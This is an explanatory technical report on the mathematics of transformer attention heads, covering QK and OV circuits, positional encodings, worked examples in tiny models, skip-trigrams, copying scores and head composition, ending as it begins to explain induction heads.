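# From toy transformers to large ones: what it would take to analyse value circuits and the geometry of embeddings and positions

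## What an attention head computes, and what changes with size

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes a stretch of text and scores every candidate for the next piece. Its characteristic part is the attention head, which copies information from earlier places in the text to the current one. Mechanistic interpretability uses a trained network's weights and internal values to work out what the network computes.

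The cleanest results in that field concern very small networks. For a transformer with one attention head and two input tokens, the whole output is a short sum that a reader can inspect term by term. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 128 heads in each of 126 layers, and nobody has written out a model of that size in the same way. The basic equation for a head is the same in both models, so the difficulty must come from the number of heads, the other parts around them, and what a head's input contains by the time it reaches the head.

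### From text to vectors and back

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a learned vector of d numbers, which the model looks up in a table called the embedding matrix, W_E. Word order needs separate treatment. GPT-2 and other older models keep a second table with one position vector for each place in the sequence, and add the two vectors together:

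x_i = (embedding of token i) + (position vector i)

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most current models use rotary encoding, which applies position inside the attention heads instead of adding a position vector to the token embedding. This affects what a head can copy. In GPT-2, a head that copies from position i receives the position vector mixed in with the token, whereas under rotary encoding the starting vector holds only the token.

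The vector x_i is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers exchange information. In this literature, to "read" from the stream means to multiply it by a matrix, and to "write" means to add to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

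The final vector is a sum, so the logits are a sum too. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) derive this in *Formulation*, a set of university course notes, by moving W_U inside the sum, which gives each component its own contribution to each logit. This is the main reason small models are legible.

A layer normally has two blocks. The attention block holds several heads side by side. The other block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies back down:

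MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. A product of matrices is still a matrix, but the function σ is nonlinear, so σ(a + b) is not σ(a) + σ(b), and the contributions of earlier components can no longer be separated after an MLP. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the toy models they analysed and called this a major weakness, since MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from Meta, gives dimensions that imply a higher share, about four fifths, excluding the embedding and output tables.

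Layer normalisation is a smaller problem. Before a block reads a residual vector, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned offset. Elhage and colleagues show that one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so it changes from token to token and from layer to layer. For any one input, each divisor is just a number, so the sum is still a sum, with rescaled terms. But terms that pass through different sets of layers are rescaled by different amounts, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

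### One head, step by step

Let x_j be the normalised residual vector that an attention head receives at position j. The head has four learned matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each map a vector of d numbers to a vector of d_h numbers, and W_O maps a vector of d_h numbers back to one of d numbers. The head dimension d_h is small, often 64 or 128. The head computes its output at position i as follows.

1. Query: q_i = W_Q x_i, a short vector for the current position.
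2. Key: k_j = W_K x_j, one for each position j up to and including i.
3. Score: s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_h. The dot product is large when the query and the key point the same way.
4. Softmax: a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik). This turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The table of all these weights is the attention pattern.
5. Value: v_j = W_V x_j, the content available for copying from position j.
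6. Output: the head averages the values with the attention weights, r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the residual stream at position i.

For example, with two tokens and scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the head writes 0.88 W_O W_V x_1 + 0.12 W_O W_V x_2. The next section extends a similar example to the logits.

The heads within a layer run independently, and their outputs add up. Textbooks usually present them as one operation that stacks the results r_i of all heads into a long vector, then multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and find that the operation equals a sum of each head's result multiplied by its own block, W_O. A researcher can therefore write down one head's contribution without referring to the others.

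### Two circuits in one head

Substituting the definitions into each other removes the queries, keys and values altogether:

s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_h

output at i = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The head's four matrices combine into two products. The first, W_Qᵀ W_K, is the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to. The second, W_OV = W_O W_V, is the OV circuit or value circuit, which determines what the head moves from those positions and how it writes it to the output. The head's only nonlinear step is the softmax, which is applied only to the QK circuit's scores.

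Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating attention patterns and the value path separately. If we run an attention-only model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, however many layers the model has. This makes the value path the easier half of the problem, but only while the patterns are fixed, and each new text needs its own patterns.

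The OV circuit has two algebraic properties that the rest of the report depends on. The first is low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can produce. W_V maps d numbers to d_h numbers and W_O maps those back to d, so the blog post *Rethinking Value and Output Matrices in Multi-Head Attention* (2025) describes their product as a d × d matrix with rank at most d_h. In Muse Glimmer 30B, d is 6,656 and d_h is 128, so one OV product has over 44 million entries but can pass on at most 128 independent directions. The remaining 6,528 or more dimensions at the attended position have no effect on what the head writes. Moving more information from the same position requires a second head with the same attention pattern, and Elhage and colleagues report that models sometimes use one.

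The other property is that only the product is well defined. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, set this out for any invertible matrix S of size d_h × d_h. Replace W_V by S⁻¹ W_V and W_O by W_O S. Then

(W_O S)(S⁻¹ W_V) = W_O W_V

and the head behaves exactly as before, although every number in both matrices may have changed. The QK side has a matching freedom. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, shows that W_Qᵀ W_K also stays the same under any invertible change of basis inside the head, provided W_Q and W_K change in compensating ways. Rotary encoding narrows the choice for queries and keys.

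This is easy to overlook when inspecting real weights. The seventeenth coordinate of a value vector has no meaning of its own, because training could equally well have produced a model with identical behaviour and a different seventeenth coordinate. The lengths of value vectors can also mislead. Elhage and colleagues shade their attention diagrams by the length of the value vector at each source position to show how much a head moves from there, but an S that stretches some directions more than others changes the relative lengths of these vectors without changing the output. The length of W_O v_j stays the same under any such S. Bento lists the singular values of the value-output product, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, among the quantities that do not depend on the basis.

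The algebra also allows a model to split one job between heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head is equivalent to two heads with the same QK circuit, where one has a fraction α of the OV circuit and the other has the remaining 1 − α.

### Shared value matrices and gates

The head described so far has its own four matrices. In many recent models, heads share some of these matrices. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *GQA* (2023) presents this design as a midpoint between ordinary multi-head attention, where every head has its own keys and values, and multi-query attention, where all the heads in a layer share a single set. Sharing is meant to save memory, because a model stores keys and values while it generates text.

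The heads in a group share a value matrix W_V, so their OV circuits are W_O¹ W_V, W_O² W_V and so on. They all read the same d_h directions of the residual stream but differ in where they write. Muse Glimmer 30B has 32 query heads in each layer but only 2 value matrices, so the 32 OV circuits of a layer together read at most 256 of the 6,656 dimensions. Sharing W_V also reduces the freedom to change basis. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all heads in a group must share one change of basis between value and output, because altering W_V alters the input to every W_O in the group. On the query-key side, *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts G·D undetermined parameters in a layer with G groups, head dimension D and rotary encoding, compared with H·D² in a basic layer with H heads.

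Muse Glimmer 30B also uses gated attention, which multiplies a head's result by numbers that depend on the current token. The model's reported parameter total matches a gate with one such number for each coordinate of each head. If the gate acts just before W_O, as is common, the head applies W_O G_i W_V, where G_i is a diagonal matrix that changes with position i. The rank is still at most 128, but most changes of basis now alter the head's behaviour. W_O W_V alone also no longer determines the head's output, so anyone who reads value circuits from weights would have to account for the gate first.

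### How large the models are

GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, has been a standard subject for interpretability work. In the table, it comes between the toy models and three larger open-weight models. "Heads" means query heads.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Value matrices per layer | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-head toy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | any small number |
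| One-layer model of Elhage and colleagues | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | about 50,000 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 12 | 50,257 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 8 | 128,000 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | 32 | 1,664 | 2 | 202,048 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | 8 | 128,000 |

The companies that sell closed frontier models do not publish how many attention heads those models have, so the last row is not an upper limit. A model's layer count also does not always measure its depth. According to the catalogue *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model of November 2026, has 24 distinct layers but runs the middle 12 three times, for 48 layer applications per token. Each head in those middle layers therefore applies the same OV circuit to three different inputs.

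Vocabulary size matters because the natural way to make an OV circuit readable is to extend it to tokens at both ends. The product W_U W_OV W_E has one entry for each pair of tokens, giving the amount by which full attention to the first token raises the logit of the second. Elhage and colleagues count about 2.5 billion entries for a single head with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. With Muse Glimmer 30B's vocabulary, there would be about 41 billion. A computer can store the table in factored form because its rank is low, so the hard part is reading it.

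However, depth limits the token table's usefulness more than head count does. The table describes a head exactly only if the head reads embeddings directly, as first-layer heads do. These make up 12 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and 128 of the 16,128 (0.8%) in Llama 3 405B. Every other head reads a residual vector to which earlier heads and MLPs have added their outputs. Its W_OV is still well defined, but its input is no longer a token embedding, and the number of paths from a token to the head grows rapidly with depth.

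### Terms for the study of larger models

If the input to a head is not a token, researchers need another unit to describe it. They usually use the feature, a direction or component in a model's activations (its internal values on a given text) that represents something nameable, such as "this text is in French" or "this noun is plural". A residual vector would then be a sum of the features present at that position, each weighted by its strength. Each study has to justify the assumption that all of a model's activations break up this way.

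A model uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions fits only d directions at exact right angles but many more at nearly right angles, so a model can store extra features, though they interfere with each other somewhat. There is a lot of pressure on the residual stream to store features this way. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

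A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model to undo superposition. It approximates an activation vector x as a sum a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + …, where the f's are directions from a learned dictionary much larger than d, and only a few of the a's are above zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the texts on which a_j is large and try to name the feature f_j.

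The remaining two methods are interventions. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts, and measures how the output changes. If the output gets worse, the component mattered on the texts tested. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because another head may supply the same information.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that usually differ in one detail, such as a person's name. The researcher saves an activation from the first run and puts it in the same place in the second. If the second answer shifts towards the first, the activation carries the detail in a form that the rest of the model uses.

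## The one-head, two-token model, solved term by term

Writing out the output of the one-head, two-token model term by term shows where the token vectors, the position vectors and the value circuit each enter a prediction, so analysing it doesn't require interventions or learned dictionaries.

An even smaller case, in which a head can see only one token, isolates the value circuit, because softmax gives that token a weight of 1 and the QK circuit has no effect. The blog post *Bigram 1* uses such a model for a random walk around a circle of numbered tokens. The model has one attention layer, no MLP and no position vectors, and it uses the same table of vectors for embedding and unembedding. Without W_OV, the model could only predict its input token, so it could not predict the walk.

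With two tokens, the model predicts the next token from position 2, where the head can attend to position 1 or to position 2 itself. Let W_QK stand for W_Qᵀ W_K / √d_h, so that it includes the scaling, and let a be the attention weight on token 1. Softmax over two scores simplifies to

a = exp(s_21) / (exp(s_21) + exp(s_22)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_21 − s_22)))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function of s_21 − s_22, which climbs from 0 to 1 as the difference grows. Both scores use the same query, x_2, so

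a = sigmoid(x_2ᵀ W_QK (x_1 − x_2))

Token 2 receives the remaining weight, 1 − a. The head's output joins x_2 in the residual stream, and the unembedding turns the sum into logits:

logits = W_U [x_2 + W_OV (a x_1 + (1 − a) x_2)]

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, write the same equation for any number of heads and tokens.

### The output as six terms

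Each x_i is a token embedding plus a position vector, e_i + p_i. Substituting this and multiplying out gives

logits = W_U e_2 + W_U p_2
+ a W_U W_OV e_1 + a W_U W_OV p_1
+ (1 − a) W_U W_OV e_2 + (1 − a) W_U W_OV p_2

The first line holds the two direct terms, which bypass the head. W_U e_2 raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token according to token 2 alone. The prediction always comes from position 2, so W_U p_2 adds a fixed bias to each of these logits, whatever the input.

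The other four are value terms. W_U W_OV e_1 is one column of the token table from the previous section, and the head adds it with weight a. W_U W_OV p_1 is a list of numbers, one per output token. The head adds this list whenever it attends to position 1, whatever token is there. Once a is known, all six terms are matrix products. With n tokens, the expansion has 2 + 2n terms.

Elhage and colleagues leave position out of their main equations because there are several competing schemes for encoding it, which would complicate the equations. In the models they trained, position vectors affect the queries and keys. If the values and the residual stream contain no position vectors, three of the six terms disappear, leaving only the token terms.

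### The attention score as eight terms

The number a also has an expansion. Call the input to the sigmoid z. Then

z = e_2ᵀ W_QK e_1 + e_2ᵀ W_QK p_1 + p_2ᵀ W_QK e_1 + p_2ᵀ W_QK p_1
− e_2ᵀ W_QK e_2 − e_2ᵀ W_QK p_2 − p_2ᵀ W_QK e_2 − p_2ᵀ W_QK p_2

Only the first of these eight products depends on both tokens. The third depends on token 1 alone, the two position-position products are constants, and the remaining four depend on token 2 alone. For a vocabulary of N tokens, the score therefore reduces to one N × N table, two lists of N numbers and a constant.

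Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, split a single attention score into word-to-word, word-to-position, position-to-word and position-to-position products. The eight terms here are two such sets of four, one for each key, with the second subtracted from the first. Ke and colleagues plotted the four kinds of product for a batch of sentences in BERT, a language model that reads a whole passage at once, and the two kinds that mix words and positions looked uniform. The researchers suggest that a word has little connection with its absolute position, partly because BERT's training inputs join sentences from different documents.

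Uniform terms have little effect on attention, because adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax output. In the two-token formula, that amount cancels in the subtraction. Ke and colleagues drop the mixed products and give words and positions separate matrices. They also treat the marker at the start of BERT's input separately from other positions. With these changes, the model averaged 84.5 on GLUE, a set of tests of English understanding, against 83.0 for the standard design. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the changes, but it suggests that dropping the mixed products did little harm.

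### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and three dimensions. The first two coordinates hold the token's identity and the third holds its position:

e_A = (1, 0, 0), e_B = (0, 1, 0), p_1 = (0, 0, 1), p_2 = (0, 0, −1)

Let W_QK be zero except for a −1 in row 3, column 3, and let W_OV be the diagonal matrix diag(3, 3, 0). The unembedding uses coordinate 1 as the logit of A and coordinate 2 as the logit of B.

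On the input "A B", the vectors are x_1 = (1, 0, 1) and x_2 = (0, 1, −1). Six of the eight score terms involve a token embedding, and they are zero because W_QK uses only the third coordinate, where token embeddings are zero. The other two are p_2ᵀ W_QK p_1 = 1 and −p_2ᵀ W_QK p_2 = 1. So z = 2 and a = sigmoid(2) = 0.881.

The table gives the six output terms. Its last column shows what each term contributes to the third coordinate of the residual stream, before the unembedding, in a variant of the model. In this variant the last entry of W_OV is 1, so W_OV = diag(3, 3, 1).

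| Term | Logit of A | Logit of B | Third coordinate in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, token 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct, position 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Value, token 1 | 2.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Value, position 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Value, token 2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Value, position 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Sum | 2.64 | 1.36 | −0.24 |

Softmax over the logits 2.64 and 1.36 gives A a probability of 0.78. The model predicts a repeat of the first token.

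The attention weight is also 0.881 on the other three inputs, because it depends only on position. "B A" mirrors "A B", so B gets a probability of 0.78. On "A A" the logits are 4 and 0, so A gets 0.98, and by symmetry B gets 0.98 on "B B". The rule "predict the first token" therefore holds for every possible input.

The terms also show how much the prediction depends on attention. On "A B", the logit of A is 3a and the logit of B is 4 − 3a, because the direct path favours B. The model predicts A only if a is above two thirds. If the head attended equally to both positions, the logits would be 1.5 and 2.5, and the model would predict B even though its value circuit had not changed.

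In the variant, the logits and the token table W_U W_OV W_E stay the same, because the unembedding gives the third coordinate zero weight. But the head now adds 2a − 1 = 0.76 to the third coordinate of the residual stream, making it −0.24 instead of the original model's −1. A later layer could use this to recover how strongly the head attended to position 1. The change has no effect in a one-layer model, but in a deeper one, two heads with identical token tables could affect later layers quite differently.

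### A trained model with readable terms

The weights in that example are set by hand, but training can produce weights that are just as easy to interpret when the task has a simple rule. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, one head, 32 dimensions and learned position vectors, with no MLP and no layer normalisation.

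Gross and colleagues split the output much as above. They add the average position vector to the token embeddings and treat only the deviations from that average as positional. This leaves five tables: one for the direct path, two for the value circuit and two for the attention score.

Only two of the five matter. The token table for the score has one dominant direction, with a singular value about 620 times the next largest. The score hardly depends on the query and rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number attended to. A number therefore gets exp(1.24), or about 3.4, times the attention of the number just below it. Even if the other three inputs are all one below the maximum, the maximum gets about 53% of the attention.

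The token table for the value circuit has large positive entries on its diagonal, so the head copies what it attends to. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four inputs are that small in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The direct path and both position tables contribute almost nothing. When Gross and colleagues set the position part of the score to zero, accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

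They then tested how complete this account was by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible sequences takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that uses the split into paths needs about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees 95.3%. Shorter proofs, which rely on more of the interpretation, need about 2²¹ operations but guarantee at most 70%. The gap comes from small parts of the matrices that the interpretation does not explain, for which the proof must use worst-case bounds.

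The analysis of the value circuit was especially hard to shorten. Gross and colleagues could not bound the circuit's behaviour efficiently without multiplying out the full token table, and they connect this to gaps in their understanding of how a low-rank product copies so many tokens. On the score side, approximating the embedding, query and key matrices separately gave small errors in each, but these compounded, and the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues expect a similar problem across the layers of larger networks.

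Other rule-based tasks also fit into very small models. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) found that a one-layer model with two heads could solve a symbolic version of the task of identifying which of two named people receives something.

### Memorising pairs that follow no rule

A memorisation task places different demands on the same equation. Suppose the attention weight a were fixed. Each logit would then be a function of token 1 plus a function of token 2, and so would the lead of A's logit over B's. Now ask the model to answer A when its two tokens match and B when they differ. Because the lead is a sum of two separate functions,

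lead("A A") + lead("B B") = lead("A B") + lead("B A")

The task requires the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative, so no value circuit can solve it with fixed attention. To store arbitrary pairs, the attention weight must vary from pair to pair.

For example, one trained model has five tokens, three dimensions and three heads of dimension 3, and must memorise one correct next token for each of the 25 possible input pairs. It applies layer normalisation directly to the token embeddings, before adding position. Subtracting the mean confines the three-dimensional embeddings to a plane, and dividing by the standard deviation then puts them on a circle. Each input pair is therefore two points on a circle, and the set of all such pairs is a torus, the surface of a ring. It can be drawn as a flat square with opposite edges treated as joined.

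The 25 real inputs form a grid on this square because both positions use the same five embeddings. The network also predicts a token at every point in between, so colouring the square by predicted token produces a complete map of its behaviour. The borders between the colours are intricate, mainly because of the attention patterns.

#### The unembedding and the attention score

The model predicts token c when the final vector x satisfies w_c · x ≥ w_c′ · x for every other token c′, where w_c is the row of the unembedding matrix W_U for token c. Only the direction of x affects the prediction, so each token corresponds to a region on a sphere. These regions are weighted Voronoi cells, each surrounding its token's centre, and longer rows of W_U give larger cells. To memorise a pair, the attention layer has to move the pair's final vector into the correct token's cell.

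The attention score is also exactly describable. Let θ_1 and θ_2 be the angles of the two tokens on the circle. Each of the eight score terms then becomes a combination of waves in these angles:

- The token-token product e_2ᵀ W_QK e_1 gives sines and cosines of θ_1 + θ_2 and θ_1 − θ_2, four waves in all.
- The product e_2ᵀ W_QK e_2 gives a sine and a cosine of 2θ_2, plus a constant.
- The mixed products of tokens and positions give a sine and a cosine of θ_1 and the same for θ_2, another four waves.
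- The position-position products add only to the constant.

Counting the constant, there are 11 harmonics. The same matrix acts in both token-token products, so the coefficients for θ_1 + θ_2 also determine those for 2θ_2, leaving 9 free parameters. A head of dimension 1 has 7 harmonics and 5 free parameters. The result is a trigonometric polynomial. The curves where it equals zero separate inputs on which the head attends mainly to token 1 from those on which it attends mainly to token 2. Varying the parameters produces a wide range of curves, which are hard to describe more simply.

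#### Where the reading fails

The value circuit is much harder to interpret here than in the maximum task. One can draw a head's averaged input as a colour at each point of the torus, with its three coordinates as the amounts of red, green and blue. W_OV then changes the palette and its intensity. This change means little on its own, because the unembedding acts only on the sum of the heads' outputs. In that sum, each border between colours can still be traced to the attention pattern of a particular head. But after the unembedding, neither the borders nor the colours obviously correspond to the predicted tokens.

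The three heads' separate accuracies do not add up to the accuracy of the whole model, as they should if each head stored its own share of the 25 pairs. This is only weak evidence against such a division, because training never required a head to predict alone. A gentler test is to vary how much each head contributes. Accuracy over all pairs is highest when the heads contribute equally. For pairs with a given answer, accuracy sometimes depends mostly on one head, sometimes depends on two, and sometimes shows no visible pattern. The outcome changes with the random seed.

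Training the three heads one at a time, freezing each before starting the next, gave worse results than training them together. Sequential training should favour a solution in which each head does a separate part of the task, so the result gives no evidence that such a solution is better. The comparison is not entirely even, because the later heads had less training time than the first. In language models, researchers use the term attention superposition for a related problem, in which one attention behaviour is spread over several heads.

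The work of Dana and colleagues suggests why a single value circuit might look meaningless on this task. They prove that one attention layer with H heads can store at least H·d_h + d arbitrary associations. They first choose attention patterns that make the heads' averaged inputs sufficiently different across the stored sequences, then solve one system of linear equations for all the heads' output matrices together. Each head's W_O is chosen only to make the heads' total output correct, so there is no reason to expect it to make sense on its own. Trained models need not use this construction, but their loss also depends only on the total.

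Experiments by Dana and colleagues also suggest that capacity comes from the attention patterns. They trained one-layer models on all 2,500 pairs from a 50-token vocabulary. Accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads but quadratically with head dimension, up to the embedding dimension. They link the quadratic growth to more expressive attention patterns, because a higher-rank value circuit would explain only linear growth.

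The failure to find separate roles for the heads also has a less worrying explanation. Arbitrary associations have no structure, so there may have been nothing simpler for the model to learn or for a reader to find. Memorisation may also be an unusual role for attention in a full transformer. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) presents evidence that attention heads pass sequence information to the MLPs, which store the memories. Dana and colleagues did find that attention-only models memorised better than models with an MLP and the same number of parameters, but they attribute this to MLPs being harder to train.

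### What kept the algebra short

The torus model meets all six conditions below. These conditions make exact algebra possible, but whether a person can understand the result also depends on the task.

- **One layer.** Every head is a first-layer head and reads token and position vectors directly.
- **No MLP.** The six-term sum runs unbroken to the logits. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) keeps an MLP after a single head, in a model with an eight-token window and a vocabulary of 12. The same expansion gives 18 terms there, but only as far as the MLP's input. The model has just two dimensions, so its MLP maps a plane to a plane and a reader can plot what the algebra no longer separates.
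- **Normalisation moved or absent.** In the torus model, normalisation acts on each token embedding alone, which gives every token a fixed point on the circle. In its usual place, the divisor would depend on the token and the position together.
- **Known inputs.** Every vector that reaches the head is the sum of two table entries, and there are few enough combinations to check them all.
- **Few dimensions.** This condition helps with drawing more than with algebra. *Clustering Head* uses two dimensions for a modular-addition task so that each layer's development during training fits in a plane, and then extends its findings to larger embeddings. The 32-dimensional models of Gross and colleagues are too large to draw in this way, yet their tables are readable.
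- **Additive positions.** Writing x_i as e_i + p_i is what separates token terms from position terms. Under rotary encoding, the score does not split into these eight products.

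## One- and two-layer models read from their weights, and how the paths multiply

A model of ordinary text needs a larger vocabulary and more heads than the two-token model, but with a single attention layer the algebra barely changes. Elhage and colleagues applied it to attention-only language models with 12 heads per layer. In these models, first-layer value circuits read only token embeddings.

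Write 1 for leaving every residual vector in place, and h for the operation that produces a head's output. A one-layer model then applies the following operation to its input tokens:

W_U (1 + h_1 + h_2 + … + h_12) W_E

Multiplying out the bracket gives 13 terms, one for each path from the input embeddings to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion.

The direct path, W_U W_E, can at best represent how often each token follows another. In trained models it tends to represent pairs that no broader grammatical rule explains, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other 12 paths goes through one head.

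### Skip-trigrams

A path through one head involves three tokens. The head attends from the current token to an earlier source token, and the source token changes the logit of a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these three tokens a skip-trigram. An example is "keep … in mind", where "keep" is the source token, "in" is the current token and "mind" becomes more likely. Two tables describe all of a head's skip-trigrams. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E scores each pair of current and source tokens, and W_U W_OV W_E gives the effect of each source token on each output. A researcher can search both tables for large entries without running the model.

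Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. When a head attends to a token, it raises that token's logit, and it attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some of this copying depends on how the text is split into tokens. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but without a space it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

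Splitting each triple between two tables also causes predictable mistakes. One table links "keep" to the current token and the other links "keep" to the output, but neither links the current token to the output. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their tables. Other heads or the direct path may partly correct them.

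### Competition inside the softmax

In a one-layer model, the effect of one skip-trigram depends on which others are present, because a head's attention weights must sum to 1. When the head attends more to one token, it attends less to the others, so the model is not just a list of skip-trigrams whose effects add up.

A small task shows the difference. The input is "so" or "not", then "good" or "bad", then a colon. The model must answer "+" for "so good" and "not bad", and "−" for "so bad" and "not good". No list of additive skip-trigrams can solve this, for the same reason that none can solve the earlier task of telling whether two tokens match.

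Two heads in one layer can. The table gives their attention scores from the colon and what each token makes them write.

| Token | Score, head 1 | Head 1 writes | Score, head 2 | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| not | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| good | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| bad | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| colon | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

After "so", head 1 gives "good" an attention weight of about 0.9999. After "not", it gives "good" about 0.00005, because "not" takes nearly all the attention. Head 1 therefore handles inputs with "so", and head 2 those with "not".

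Value circuits can't be read from their largest entries alone. A search for large entries in head 1's value table would miss "not", which has no effect in that table but switches the whole head off. The attention scores can't be read individually either. With a score of 0 for "good", the head may attend to the word or ignore it, depending on the other scores.

Elhage and colleagues note the dependence on other tokens in a footnote. They compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database, where we know how it works but there are far too many entries to hold in mind. That seems slightly too generous, since one can read a database entry on its own. We can't tell from the weights alone how much trained language models use this kind of competition, because that depends on which tokens occur together in real text.

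### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

Each value table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers need summaries. Copying is natural to summarise because a copying head maps a token to itself. The full OV matrix is M = W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector v of M is a combination of tokens for which Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, the combination might contrast plural words with singular ones, so that attending to a word of either kind raises the logits of that kind and lowers those of the other.

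A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so a strong positive bias is evidence of copying. The usual score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which runs from −1 to 1. It takes little compute because M has at most d_h non-zero eigenvalues, and they are the same as those of W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 × 64 in these models. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy, which agrees with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables.

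The score can still mislead. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and a head with the value table

| | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 4 | 2 |
| Logit of B | −3 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the head gets a perfect copying score of 1. But it favours A whichever token it attends to, and attending to B lowers B's logit. The eigenvalues always have the same sum as the diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues are aware of such cases and treat the score as strong evidence, not proof.

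The definition of copying is also unclear, because a head can copy something meaningful without copying any particular token. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

### Three ways for heads to combine

In a two-layer model, a second-layer head reads a residual stream that already contains the first layer's outputs. It can use those outputs in three ways, depending on which of its matrices reads them.

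- **Query composition:** W_Q reads an earlier head's output at the current position, which changes what the later head looks for.
- **Key composition:** W_K reads an earlier head's output at a source position, which changes which searches that position matches.
- **Value composition:** W_V reads an earlier head's output at a source position, which changes what the later head moves.

Only value composition adds new paths to the logits when attention patterns are fixed. If g stands for a second-layer head and h for a first-layer head, the expansion is

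(1 + Σ g)(1 + Σ h) = 1 + Σ h + Σ g + Σ gh

Each product gh is a virtual head. Its OV circuit is the product of the two heads' OV circuits, W_OV^g W_OV^h, and its attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns, A^g A^h. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but no heads that attend two tokens back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do this.

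To measure how strongly two heads compose, they multiply the relevant matrices and compare the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. For value composition the measure is

‖W_OV^g W_OV^h‖ / (‖W_OV^g‖ ‖W_OV^h‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They then subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. In the two-layer model they studied most closely, the main result was key composition between one previous-token head and several second-layer heads. The first version of this analysis showed no other significant composition, but a bug in the code had hidden some. The corrected figures show that two of these second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. So even with 24 heads and the complete weights, the original reading missed some of the connections.

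### How an induction head works

These second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose the text contains "A B" and later reaches "A" again. The model predicts "B" as follows.

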